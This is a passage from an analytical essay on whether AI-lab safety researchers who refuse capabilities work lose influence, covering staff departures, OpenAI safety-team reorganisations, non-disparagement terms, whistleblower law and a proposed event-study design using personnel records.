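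Leike had a senior job and a public promise from his employer, but by his own account he could not get what his team needed. This is good evidence that a safety leader can have high status but little influence. It does little to show that labs penalise researchers for refusing capabilities work, because Leike had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which served capabilities as well as safety. OpenAI may have neglected safety research regardless of who led it. Leike may also have suffered from losing an ally, since Sutskever, who led the team with him, had lost much of his power after the failed attempt to remove Altman.

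Every team at a lab wants more computing power, so to judge how badly OpenAI treated Leike's team, we would have to compare the share of the team's requests that OpenAI granted with the share it granted to capabilities teams. Leike kept his standing in the field. He moved to Anthropic within weeks and led similar research there.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose the money made him more believable, as giving up shares did for Coxon. He later led *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI that the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had read. It is much harder to establish whether anyone at OpenAI had listened to him less because of his views.

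Coxon's case is weaker evidence of marginalisation than its publicity suggests. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He left because he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He did not say that managers had ignored him. Nolan reported that Coxon criticised staff at OpenAI, his previous employer, for not having "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and said that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to win.

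Robinson resigned from OpenAI over safety concerns and told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken. He had led the writing of its safety reports, so he would have been well placed to see whether warnings in drafts changed any releases. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports in October 2026. A broken culture could mean that leaders ignore safety staff or just that people work too hard, and only the first would bear on how much influence safety staff have. His departure is also not evidence of how OpenAI treats people who refuse capabilities work, since writing safety reports is safety work.

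### Critics who kept their jobs

After Coxon resigned, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, as Nolan reported. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

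Many companies would not tolerate such remarks from a senior employee about their main product. The two men's cases are evidence against the idea that an AI lab pushes out anyone who voices serious concern, but not against a penalty for refusing work, because both work at the lab and neither is known to have declined anything. Their opinions also do them less harm at Anthropic than they might elsewhere, since Amodei himself says that AI companies must slow down. A harder test would be how Anthropic treated a team leader who demanded a permanent stop.

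Hubinger and Balesni gave almost the same estimate of the danger within a few days of each other. Hubinger was still leading his team, while Balesni lost his job about three weeks later. Comparing them is a weak test of whether the estimate was the reason, because they worked for different companies and Balesni was also negotiating with outsiders over sensitive matters. A better comparison would be an OpenAI researcher who made the same public estimate and had no such contacts. If that person still has the same job and the same access to executives, Balesni's estimate probably wasn't why he lost his job.

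No researcher at a frontier lab appears to have publicly described refusing capabilities work and staying, whether they kept their influence for years or lost it. Such people may well exist, because labs employ hundreds of safety researchers and sometimes ask staff to change teams. Those who kept their influence have little reason to publicise a refusal that might embarrass their colleagues, and those who lost it may stay quiet to keep their jobs.

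### Refusing as a group

In 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates sensitive computers from others. Google wanted the feature to win military contracts, and Bloomberg reported that June that the engineers did not want to help the government wage war. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had postponed the feature after hearing their objections, while another said the engineers had got it scaled down. Colleagues who admired the engineers called them the Group of Nine.

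On either account, these engineers refused to do a task and changed a decision. They were influential before they refused, which fits the experiments in which rank protects a refuser. They also acted together, so Google could not just give the task to a colleague. Bloomberg did not report what happened to their careers, and their success may have harmed them later.

The nine engineers' refusal coincided with a larger protest against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google eventually abandoned the contract. The engineers might have achieved much less without this wider protest.

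Their success did not last. Google later sold an air-gapped version of its cloud, and in February 2025 it removed its website's commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In late April 2026, it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal. Project Maven also continued without Google, and the military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. A study that measured the protesters' influence only in 2018 would have overstated what they achieved.

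In May 2026, Google DeepMind staff in London who had already joined the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to ask the company to recognise it. Their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, an independent ethics body and an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. When the result came out, DeepMind told Nolan that there had been no vote to unionise.

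CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reported that DeepMind's leaders rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to continue talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The two sides had 20 working days, which they could extend. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that the unions could ask an independent committee to force recognition if the talks failed. On 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that a vote was coming soon. About 1,200 people would be able to take part, and the organisers hoped more than half would.

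Even if staff win, they might not gain a right to refuse work. Steinhorn reports DeepMind's legal argument that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law partly supports the company, because a union that wins compulsory recognition can only insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and would need DeepMind's agreement to discuss anything else.

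Winning this right would protect refusers' jobs more than their influence. The ethics body might do more for their influence if it had power over projects. A DeepMind researcher similarly told Nolan that staff could regain leverage through a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Accounts of the staff's bargaining power differ. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened it since 2018. Union supporters told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing people and has not laid anyone off in years. Both accounts may be right, because a specialist in training Gemini is harder to replace than most Google employees. Liguori, who took part in the union drive, put pressure on DeepMind by resigning over military contracts and publishing her employment terms. The company then began looking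 at ways to amend the lifelong ban on criticising it.

The campaign could also lead staff to actually refuse capabilities work. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve products such as Gemini. They would be protesting military use rather than the dangers of more capable AI. Liguori told Steinhorn that she was not saying a strike was close.

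### How many were refusals

None of the individuals in the tables is known to have refused capabilities work. The Google engineers come closest, because they turned down an assigned task and we know something about what happened next. They seem to have won at first, but they acted as a group, and the task was to build an air gap, which is security work for a cloud service. The public record therefore contains no clear case of an individual who refused capabilities work and stayed.

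The dismissal rate for critics depends on which group we count. Apart from the engineers, the tables cover 15 people, of whom seven lost their jobs (counting Gebru), six resigned and two were still in their posts when they spoke out. That is a dismissal rate of 47%. Among the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter, the rate would be below 1%, even if Korbak, Wang and Balesni all signed it and lost their jobs for doing so, which nobody has shown.

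The two figures differ so much for the same reason that retaliation rates for whistleblowers do. Most of the 15 became known because they resigned or were dismissed, while the 394 only had to sign a letter that their employer endorsed. Neither group is made up of refusers, and job loss is a poor measure of lost influence. To calculate a rate for refusers, we would need a list of everyone at a lab who had refused, including those who told only one manager.

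## Departures, safety-team reorganisations and limits on what staff can say

No lab has published a list of employees who refused capabilities work. The closest thing to a full count is Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate of how many of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left. It can show whether people worried about AI were leaving unusually fast, but not what happened to those who refused capabilities work, because it covers safety staff in general. If they were leaving unusually fast, the researchers who stayed are a poor guide to how the company treated those who left.

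### How unusual the 2024 departures were

Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, and that about 16 remained. About 14 people, or 47%, had therefore left. Kokotajlo said that people had left steadily during 2024, without coordinating.

The count relies on Kokotajlo's word. He had resigned in April, so he followed the last four months from outside, though he still had friends on the safety staff. Goldman names ten other people who left. Including Kokotajlo, that accounts for 11 of the 14 departures, if all of them were among the 30 he counted. The estimate leaves out new recruits, so it does not show how much the safety staff shrank.

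The best figures for ordinary turnover come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire (2025) found that 67% of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta as a whole. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* dates these hires to between 2021 and early 2023. If OpenAI's staff left at a constant rate, about 18% left each year, because 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67.

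Suppose each of the 30 safety staff had the same yearly chance *a* of leaving, regardless of whether the others left. Each person's chance of leaving within the eight months from January to August is then 1 − (1 − *a*)^(2/3), and the binomial formula gives the chance that at least 14 of the 30 would leave.

| Yearly leaving rate | Where the rate comes from | Expected leavers in eight months | Chance of 14 or more |
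|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Engineers at 12 large technology companies | 1.8 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 18% | OpenAI's two-year retention | 3.7 | About 1 in 220,000 |
| 30% | Assumed | 6.3 | About 1 in 620 |
| 40% | Assumed | 8.7 | About 1 in 34 |
| 50% | Assumed | 11.1 | Nearly 1 in 5 |

The 9% comes from SignalFire (2026), which also found that engineers left less often than sales staff or designers. OpenAI's 18% covers employees of every kind, so its researchers may ordinarily leave at a lower rate. One would expect 14 departures only if the yearly rate were about 61%.

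The estimate depends much more on the period covered than on the exact number of departures. If only ten of the 30 had left, the chance of losing that many at OpenAI's ordinary rate would still be about 1 in 390. But if the 30 included everyone who had worked on AGI safety in the previous two years, the chance of losing 14 would rise to about 1 in 12, and the departures would be hardly surprising.

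The assumption that people leave independently is probably the weakest part of the calculation. When a team loses its leaders, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did in May 2024, others have a reason to follow. In an extreme case, the 30 would be six groups of five friends who always stayed or left together. At the 18% rate, the chance of losing at least three groups would be about 1 in 34. OpenAI's safety staff probably did leave faster than their colleagues in 2024, but the evidence is much weaker than odds of 1 in 220,000 suggest.

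A more recent source implies a similar ordinary departure rate. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, and in 2025 the company hired 5.7 such people for each one who left. That is a net gain of 4.7 people per departure, so 97% growth implies about 21 departures a year for every 100 existing staff. The same calculation gives about seven for Anthropic. Both figures are rough, because they combine several years of growth with one year of hiring, and some of the people who left had only just joined.

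Anthropic's low figure is partly due to how new its staff are. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of them have worked there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. People seldom quit a job that soon, so a comparison of safety staff with other staff at Anthropic would have to match them by tenure.

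Nobody has published a count like Kokotajlo's for 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported a spate of departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. But 12 executives from across the company had left that year by mid-August. Without knowing how many safety staff there were, we can't tell whether they left at a higher rate than other staff.

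### Why people leave and where they go

Kokotajlo's explanation to Goldman was that people who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was fit to publish. This is direct testimony that safety staff lost influence over publication decisions. However, he said he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, and he did not say that any of them had refused capabilities work.

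Many people leave AI labs for money. OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that rivals had lured people away with cash and with shares in companies about to go public. They also mentioned low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race.

Some DeepMind scientists had a complaint that sounds much like Kokotajlo's. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". If a shift towards products drives out everyone whose research is slow to produce results, safety researchers will leave in large numbers even at a lab that doesn't oppose safety work.

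People also change their minds about what they want to work on. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI until 2024 and then co-founded a rival, Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026 she left that company, saying that being a co-founder had affected her health. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relayed a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. A tally of safety staff who left OpenAI would include her first departure, and readers could easily assume she left in protest.

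Since October 2026, public appeals have been another possible cause of departures. Bengio has urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, and someone who takes his advice may still have had plenty of influence when they resigned. Such cases may be hard to identify by timing, because Anthropic's shares began trading in November, which will eventually make it easier for early employees to afford to leave.

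Where researchers go next offers some clues about why they left. A safety researcher who takes a similar job at another lab probably objects to her old employer more than to frontier labs in general. Leike made such a move, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the Superalignment team from him and left for Anthropic about three months later. A researcher who moves to a lower-paid job at a non-profit probably didn't leave for money. She may have lost influence at the lab or decided that no lab should build frontier systems.

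But a move to Anthropic is weak evidence, because so many people make it. Nolan reports that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. If 60% of departing safety researchers chose Anthropic and only 25% of other departing staff did, the difference would suggest that safety played a part in the researchers' choice, but it would not show whether they had lost influence before they left.

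Miles Brundage, who led the OpenAI team that advised the company and the outside world on preparing for AGI (the AGI Readiness team), resigned in October 2024 for several reasons. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), he complained that the company kept tightening the limits on what he could publish. He also thought that people outside the industry would take his warnings more seriously if he left it. His job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired senior policy staff to take over parts of it, which often happens to early employees of a fast-growing company. He still encouraged others to work at OpenAI, and the company offered him funding and early access to its models.

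### The teams OpenAI closed or merged

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work, and critics often cite this as evidence that safety staff have lost their say.

| Date | Team or post | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved the team after both leaders resigned; some members moved to other teams |
| July 2024 | Head of Preparedness | The team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, moved to another research role |
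| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | OpenAI spread the staff among other teams when Brundage left |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI reassigned the members; the leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist and later left |
| July 2026 | Head of safety systems | Heidecke left as OpenAI put safety and research under one executive |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | OpenAI divided the work among existing teams but denies that it disbanded this one |

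The Superalignment team is the only one on the list to which OpenAI publicly promised a specific amount of computing power. It promised 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units when it made the promise and 400 two years later, the team's 20 units would be 5% of the new total. OpenAI could also have met the terms of the promise by delivering most of the computing power near the end of the four years, too late for a team that closed after ten months.

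In the summer of 2024, Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep, because safety efforts could include training a chatbot to be polite and reliable, which the company would pay for anyway. To check it, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI counts as safety and how much computing power it has.

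The reassignment of a team's leader can mean several things. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, reported that Mądry stayed in the research organisation, so he may have lost control over safety assessments while keeping or gaining influence elsewhere. Achiam's new title, chief futurist, sounds senior but does not obviously give him a say in decisions about the next model. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, described the closure of Achiam's team as part of a wider effort to integrate such functions into research and products.

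The dispute over Preparedness is harder to settle, because the two sides agree on much of what happened. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent this. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

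OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects. Nobody seems to have lost their job, and the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the risks of AI that improves itself. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people who work in different teams and report to one executive still count as a team.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that the changes would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported. There is a good case for this, because a specialist working beside engineers may see a problem early enough to change the training run. A separate safety team can spend months writing warnings that engineers never read.

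The Next Web argued that under this arrangement no single team has the whole picture, and outsiders no longer know whom to hold responsible when a model becomes dangerous. A specialist may also find it harder to object when their manager also has to ship the product. But OpenAI could evidently still hold back a model. In early August, soon after the reorganisation, it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company considers critical.

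Moving safety staff into capabilities teams could affect those who refuse capabilities work differently from the rest. Suppose Colette works on a separate safety team and OpenAI moves the whole team into pretraining. Her colleagues gain influence over how the next model is built, and some start helping to build it. Colette either accepts capabilities work or becomes the only person on her new team who won't do it. Safety staff could therefore gain influence on average while refusers lose it. A lab could prevent that loss by letting people work alongside the engineers on safety tasks only.

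### Other labs, and teams that have nothing to do with safety

Reorganisations at other labs have varied. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Anthropic moved researchers from capabilities to safety work in November 2026, during its six-week delay. A former xAI employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety work there was dead, but the complaint was about how little the company did, not about a reorganisation. DeepMind does not seem to have publicly closed a major safety team.

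DeepMind broke up one of its most famous science teams, the group behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize. According to Nolan, 13 of the 29 researchers named on the main AlphaFold2 paper have left the company, and the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original group to other projects within a year. The 13 are 45% of those named, almost the same share as in Kokotajlo's count, but they left over about five years instead of eight months. OpenAI likewise closed Sora, its video generator, when Altman told staff to concentrate on the main business.

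Labs move people to whatever work their leaders consider most urgent, and many of the teams they leave behind pose no challenge to anyone. Protein scientists, for example, lost their team for reasons other than refusing capabilities work. To show that safety teams suffer more than others, a researcher would have to compare how often labs close safety teams with how often they close other research teams of similar size and age.

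Even a clear bias against safety teams would not show that refusers within them lost influence relative to their colleagues. A safety team of 20 might include five people who have refused capabilities work. If a cut in computing power took every member from four approved experiments a year to two, the refusers would lose half their experiments, but so would everyone else. If the refusers instead fell to one each while the other 15 kept four, the penalty for refusing would be severe, even though the team's total would fall only from 80 to 65, rather than to 40.

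A lab's spending on safety is therefore weak evidence of how it treats researchers who refuse capabilities work. A lab could double its safety budget and give all the new money to people who also help with pretraining, or it could underfund its safety team while its research leaders still asked a respected refuser for advice. Anyone using team closures to study refusal would need to know which members had refused and what happened to each member afterwards.

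### What staff are free to say

Most of the evidence that could answer these questions is confidential. AI researchers usually sign confidentiality agreements when they join a company, and these still apply after they leave. The Decoder reported that Kokotajlo, who gave up a fortune to stay free to criticise OpenAI, was still bound by what he had signed when he was hired.

Confidentiality hides good news as well as bad. If a refuser persuaded her managers to remove dangerous data from a training run, the details would probably be a trade secret, and neither she nor the company could easily discuss them publicly. A researcher who feels ignored can say so in general terms without revealing anything about the models. Because complaints are easier to make public than successes, refusers may look less influential than they are.

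Non-disparagement terms forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign such terms and reserved the right to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's shares for this reason. It then dropped the terms and released most former employees from those they had signed.

OpenAI may never have needed to carry out the threat, because an employee who stands to lose most of her savings will probably keep quiet whether or not her employer intends to act. The change makes it hard to compare criticism over time. If former employees complained more after May 2024 than before, they may have been angrier, or just free to say what they had thought all along.

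Unvested shares discourage criticism even without a special clause, because an employee who resigns or loses her job forfeits them. Suppose Farida has $2 million in shares that will vest over the next two years and thinks there is a 5% chance that a blunt public essay would get her fired. Publishing it would cost her about $100,000 in expected value, not counting her salary. She may publish anyway, but colleagues with milder objections probably won't. Faster vesting reduces what employees lose by speaking out or leaving early, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* says OpenAI has introduced it for new staff.

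Labs also restrict what researchers can publish while they work there. DeepMind introduced a stricter review in 2025 and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, according to Nolan. These changes made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in the company's products or could help competitors. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. The rules apply to everyone, but they probably affect safety researchers most, because finding weaknesses is a large part of their job. To distinguish this effect from a lab giving less weight to the arguments of researchers who refuse capabilities work, one could compare how often reviewers block similar papers by those researchers and by other safety researchers.

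### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

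SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Colette may qualify if she works on a safety team, but Farida, who works on pretraining, probably does not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect Farida if she reported a crime. SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, but it does not protect someone who takes her concerns to a journalist.

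SB 53's protections for reporting a danger do not extend to refusing to work. In California, as in most of the United States, a company can generally dismiss an employee for turning down a lawful task. The state's general labour law protects people who refuse to take part in something illegal, but training a more capable model is legal.

SB 53 may create an exception, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a lab ordered Colette to work on a training run that breached the lab's framework, she could argue that she was refusing to help break the law. No court seems to have ruled on this argument, and it would not help a researcher who refuses because she thinks the framework is too weak.

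Colette could also gain some protection by explaining her refusal. If she tells her manager that she is declining the transfer because a safety test has revealed a specific danger of catastrophe, the explanation may count as a protected report even though the refusal does not. If the company then dismissed her, she would have to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and it could cite her refusal as a reason.

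The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It would cover reports of security flaws, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers from AI, whatever the employee's job. As introduced, it protects people who provide information or help with an investigation, but gives no right to refuse lawful work.

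Laws on religion and belief come closer to such a right. US employers must accommodate an employee's religious practice unless doing so would impose substantial costs, and regulators extend this to moral convictions held as strongly as a religious faith. A researcher who believes that building superintelligence is deeply wrong might qualify, but one who only thinks it has a 20% chance of going badly probably would not, because that is a prediction. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, equality law protects serious philosophical beliefs, and a tribunal has applied it to a man's convictions about climate change. DeepMind could still argue that it had a good reason to require the work.

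These laws deal with dismissal, demotion and other serious harm to a person's job, and were not written to preserve anyone's influence. So if managers merely stopped consulting a researcher who had refused capabilities work, she would struggle to persuade a court that they had punished her.

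## Testing the claim with personnel and project records

A frontier lab's records contain most of the data needed to measure how refusing capabilities work affects researchers. They cover who got promoted, who received computing power, who attended release reviews and who could open which documents. The best design would follow each refuser from two years before the refusal until at least two years after it, and compare her with similar colleagues over the same period.

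### Dating and verifying a refusal

The study should count a refusal only if a manager asked someone to do a specific piece of capabilities work and that person declined. Researchers who object to such work but were never asked to do it should not be counted as having refused. The investigators would have to list in advance which tasks are capabilities work, because much work serves both safety and capabilities.

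Even a clear refusal can have several dates. Suppose Colette's manager raised the transfer in March, she turned it down in May, and her team heard about her refusal in July. Her standing may have started to slip in March, when she first seemed reluctant, so the study should count time from the request. *{did2s}* (2021), the guide to a statistical software package, describes the same precaution of moving the start date back if people may react before the event. The July date matters too, because colleagues could not hold the refusal against her until they knew about it.

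An email or a transfer form is the best evidence of a refusal. If neither exists, the investigators could accept matching accounts from the researcher and her manager, and analyse separately any refusal that only one of them remembers. Someone whose career has stalled may recall a vague conversation as a refusal, while someone who is thriving may have forgotten a similar conversation. The people who classify the refusals should therefore not know how the researchers' careers went afterwards.

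Many refusals are probably never written down. That could change at DeepMind if the union wins staff a right to refuse projects. The company would presumably need a procedure for using that right, which would produce dated records. The study would still miss people whom managers have stopped asking because they expect a refusal.

The investigators should also record why people declined. Some will have turned down the same transfer because they had a new baby or were moving to another city. They also miss the experience and contacts the job brings, but nobody will think they are judging those who took it. If Colette loses more influence than they do, the missed experience and contacts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

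### Choosing the comparison group

For each refuser, the investigators would look for colleagues who had the same grade and specialism and similar performance ratings before the request. People who accepted a similar request, as Henrik did, are the best matches, because managers thought them suitable for the same work. All the matching data has to predate the request, because later ratings may already reflect a manager's disappointment, and matching on them would hide part of the penalty.

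*Causal Inference with Groupwise Matching* (2025) sets out the theory of comparing changes over time among people who share such characteristics. In practice, matching exactly on several characteristics would soon leave too few people to compare. Five grades, eight specialisms and three bands of ratings make 120 combinations, so a lab with 1,000 other researchers would have an average of about eight in each. Adding four bands for length of service would reduce that to about two, and many refusers would have no match. It would be better to match exactly on grade and specialism and accept near matches on the rest.

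Ratings should cover at least two years. A single review may reflect an unusually good or bad year for a colleague, and her later return to normal could look like an effect of Colette's refusal.

Matching researchers on pay would also help. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have great influence at OpenAI and other leading companies while openly challenging executives. Some of them are among the most highly paid scientists in the world, and their skills are so scarce that their employers can hardly do without them. If such people are also more likely to refuse capabilities work, comparing them with average colleagues would make it look as if refusing had increased their influence.

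The investigators would also need to know who openly opposed capabilities work before the request, to compare Tunde with Farida and Colette with Henrik. Memos in which a researcher asked the leadership to postpone or cancel particular training runs would be better evidence of this than signatures on the mild July letter.

### Measuring influence

The study could record five outcomes every quarter.

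| Outcome | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Grade, and the result of each application for a new post | Slow to change, and a senior title may carry little influence |
| Computing power | Amount requested and amount received | People may ask for more than they need if they expect a cut |
| Release reviews | Whether she had a seat, and whether she could approve a release or only comment | Nobody may have listened to her |
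| Document access | Share of the documents open to her matched colleagues that she could also open | Some jobs require less access |
| Proposals adopted | Number of her written proposals that changed a decision | Misses influence through conversation |

The investigators should measure computing power from logs of what each person's projects used, because the official allocation would not include the side deals for chips that OpenAI's chief research officer has described.

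Adopted proposals are the measure closest to the definition of influence, but they take the most work to assess. Two readers who do not know who wrote a proposal could compare the plan before it with the final version and judge whether the proposal made a difference. They should also grade how demanding each proposal is for the lab, because refusers may make more of the demanding requests, which fail more often. The investigators should count adopted proposals rather than use success rates, because researchers who withhold proposals they expect to fail can have higher success rates.

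Some changes will have several possible causes. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed an independent auditing bill in California at the last minute, and its president scrapped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But a spokesperson said OpenAI's policy positions ultimately came from what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash. Dated drafts could show whether the company's position changed before or after staff objected, but not how much each cause contributed.

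The investigators should choose one main outcome in advance, preferably adopted proposals. Even if refusal affected none of the five outcomes and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. A lab or a critic could then publicise that result and ignore the others.

### The event-study equation

An event study compares people before and after something happens to them. In this one, each refuser and her comparison colleagues form a matched set, and the equation is:

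Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₘₜ + βₖRᵢ + εᵢₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yᵢₜ | The outcome for person *i* in quarter *t*, such as the number of her proposals that the lab adopted |
| αᵢ | Person *i*'s usual level, which covers lasting differences between people |
| λₘₜ | Whatever affected everyone in matched set *m* in quarter *t*, such as a shortage of computing power |
| *k* | The number of quarters since a manager made the request to the refuser in that set, which is negative before the request |
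| Rᵢ | 1 if person *i* is the refuser and 0 if she is a comparison colleague |
| βₖ | The gap between refusers and their colleagues in quarter *k*, minus the same gap in the baseline quarter |
| εᵢₜ | Luck and anything else that the equation leaves out |

The baseline is the quarter a year before the request (*k* = −4), so β₋₄ is zero by definition. Suppose the lab adopted three of Colette's proposals in that quarter, and an average of 2.5 from each of her matched colleagues. In the quarter two years after the request, it adopts one of hers and an average of two from each of them. Colette has gone from 0.5 ahead to 1 behind, so β₈ for this set is −1.5. The study would average such figures over all the refusers.

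This works only if, without the refusal, Colette's influence would have changed by the same amount as her colleagues' did, though she and her colleagues can start at different levels. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) contrasts this approach with comparing levels directly, which requires the timing of the event to be unrelated to how people would otherwise have fared. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, showed that when the dates of the event are random, the standard before-and-after comparison gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect.

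The timing of refusals isn't random, because researchers refuse capabilities work when a manager asks them to do it, and perhaps after an alarming test result or a disappointing review. When a lab reorganises a whole team and asks everyone in it to help with pretraining, managers choose the date for reasons that have little to do with any one researcher. These dates would be the most convincing ones to use in a test, although each researcher would still choose whether to refuse.

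The matched sets also avoid an error that can arise when people refuse in different years. Suppose one researcher refuses in 2025 and loses ten points of influence in each of 2025 and 2026. A colleague refuses in 2026 and loses ten points that year. A conventional analysis may include the earlier refuser in the comparison group for the later one. Since both lost ten points in 2026, the comparison would suggest that the later refusal had no effect. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) lists several papers that identify this problem.

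To avoid this problem, the investigators should compare refusers only with people who have not yet refused. Those who will refuse later are particularly useful, because they probably share Colette's views and temperament. But they may start losing influence before they refuse, so the investigators should also report a comparison with people who never refuse.

### Results with and without the current team

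Comparing Colette only with people in her current team removes the role effect, because her refusal helped to decide which team that is.

In a hypothetical example, 100 refusers and 100 matched colleagues start in similar jobs. Two years later, some people from both groups work in teams that plan training runs, where they have more influence. The few refusers in those teams joined as safety advisers.

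| | Refusers | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in planning teams | 10 | 60 |
| People in other teams | 90 | 40 |
| Adopted proposals a year, per person in planning teams | 4 | 5 |
| Adopted proposals a year, per person in other teams | 1 | 2 |
| Average for everyone | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The total gap is 2.5 proposals a year. If the investigators control for current team, the estimated gap falls to 1, because refusers are one proposal behind in both kinds of team. The other 1.5 comes from which teams they work in. The study should report both figures. If only the adjusted figure were published, a lab could truthfully say that refusers were just one proposal behind colleagues in the same team, and leave out more than half of their loss. Publishing only the total would let critics blame hostile managers for a gap that comes mostly from the distribution of jobs.

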